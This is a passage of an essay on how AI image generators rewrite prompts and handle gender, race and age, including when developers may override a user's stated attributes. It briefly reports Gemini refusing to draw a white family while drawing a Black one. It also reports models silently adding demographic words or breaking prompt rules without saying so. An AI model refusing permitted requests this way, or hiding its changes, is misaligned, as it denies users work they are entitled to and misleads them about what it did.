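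Park and colleagues also studied image generators with a built-in language model that rewrites prompts. The default system prompt strengthened gender associations when the user's prompt named no group. Removing it weakened those associations, and the language model added fewer demographic words. A user who sees only the final prompt would not see the system prompt that caused these additions.

Rewriting often helps, which is the main objection to removing it altogether. In GenEval 2, it nearly doubled the share of prompts that FLUX.1-dev followed in full. It made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, so the loss from switching it off depends on the model. Rewriting is also a weak way to add variety to a specific prompt. *DiverseVAR* (2025) notes that the more constrained a prompt is, the less room a rewriter has to vary it.

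A better design would therefore keep the rewriting but leave the user's own words about people unchanged, and highlight only what the software had added about gender, race or age. Few people would read a 120-word rewritten prompt, but most would notice a line reading "added: South Asian". This would not fix cases where the image model receives the right description but draws someone who doesn't match it.

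Other designs rely less on text. Vafa and colleagues let people start with a prompt and then choose among pictures suggested by software trained to make useful suggestions. This produced more than twice the improvement people got from rewording their prompts. *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) describes an interface in which users choose an attribute, check how it varies across a set of pictures and then adjust it. In evaluations, this improved the kinds of variety users wanted.

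A user choosing from pictures can pick only what the model offers. Automatic checking is also limited. When Abraham and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge whether pictures matched their prompts, it did little better than chance on those from GPT-Image-2 and Gemini-3-Pro-Image. The image models' mistakes were subtle, such as reversing a relation between two objects. Swapping the genders of a female doctor and a male nurse is a similar mistake, so for now a person should check the pictures.

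### When a developer may override a stated attribute

Even if users can generally overrule the software, there must be exceptions, most clearly where the result would be harmful. A product should refuse to make a sexualised picture of someone whose stated age is 12, however precisely the user words the request. It should not silently draw an adult instead, because the user may think the change is a mistake and try again, not realising that the product won't make such pictures.

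Refusing also makes more sense than changing the race when a prompt asks for a degrading caricature of a named group, because the change would only direct the insult at someone else. A developer can check whether a refusal rule is about harm by changing the group and leaving the rest of the prompt the same. Gemini failed this test in 2024, when it drew a Black family but refused to draw a white one.

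The wish for a more balanced set of people is a much weaker reason to override an attribute the user stated, and Google accepted after the Gemini controversy that a stated attribute should come first. A user may want an old white man because their comic already has four other characters, which the software cannot detect.

A request is harder to handle when the attribute it states conflicts with the one its historical subject implies, as in "a Black medieval pope." The model should normally follow the prompt, because the user has said what they want and might be illustrating a novel. A product for schools or newsrooms could reasonably apply a stricter rule, as long as it tells users.

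When a prompt contradicts itself, a developer can't avoid overriding part of it. For example, no picture can show a ten-year-old who is also visibly elderly. Abraham and colleagues told the models to return an empty scene if the rules were impossible to satisfy. Gemini-3-Pro-Image did so for 23% of 129 impossible prompts, and GPT-Image-2 for at most 1%. Otherwise, the models usually drew something that broke at least one rule, without indicating which one. If the conflict is over a person's age or race, the product should ask the user which detail to keep.
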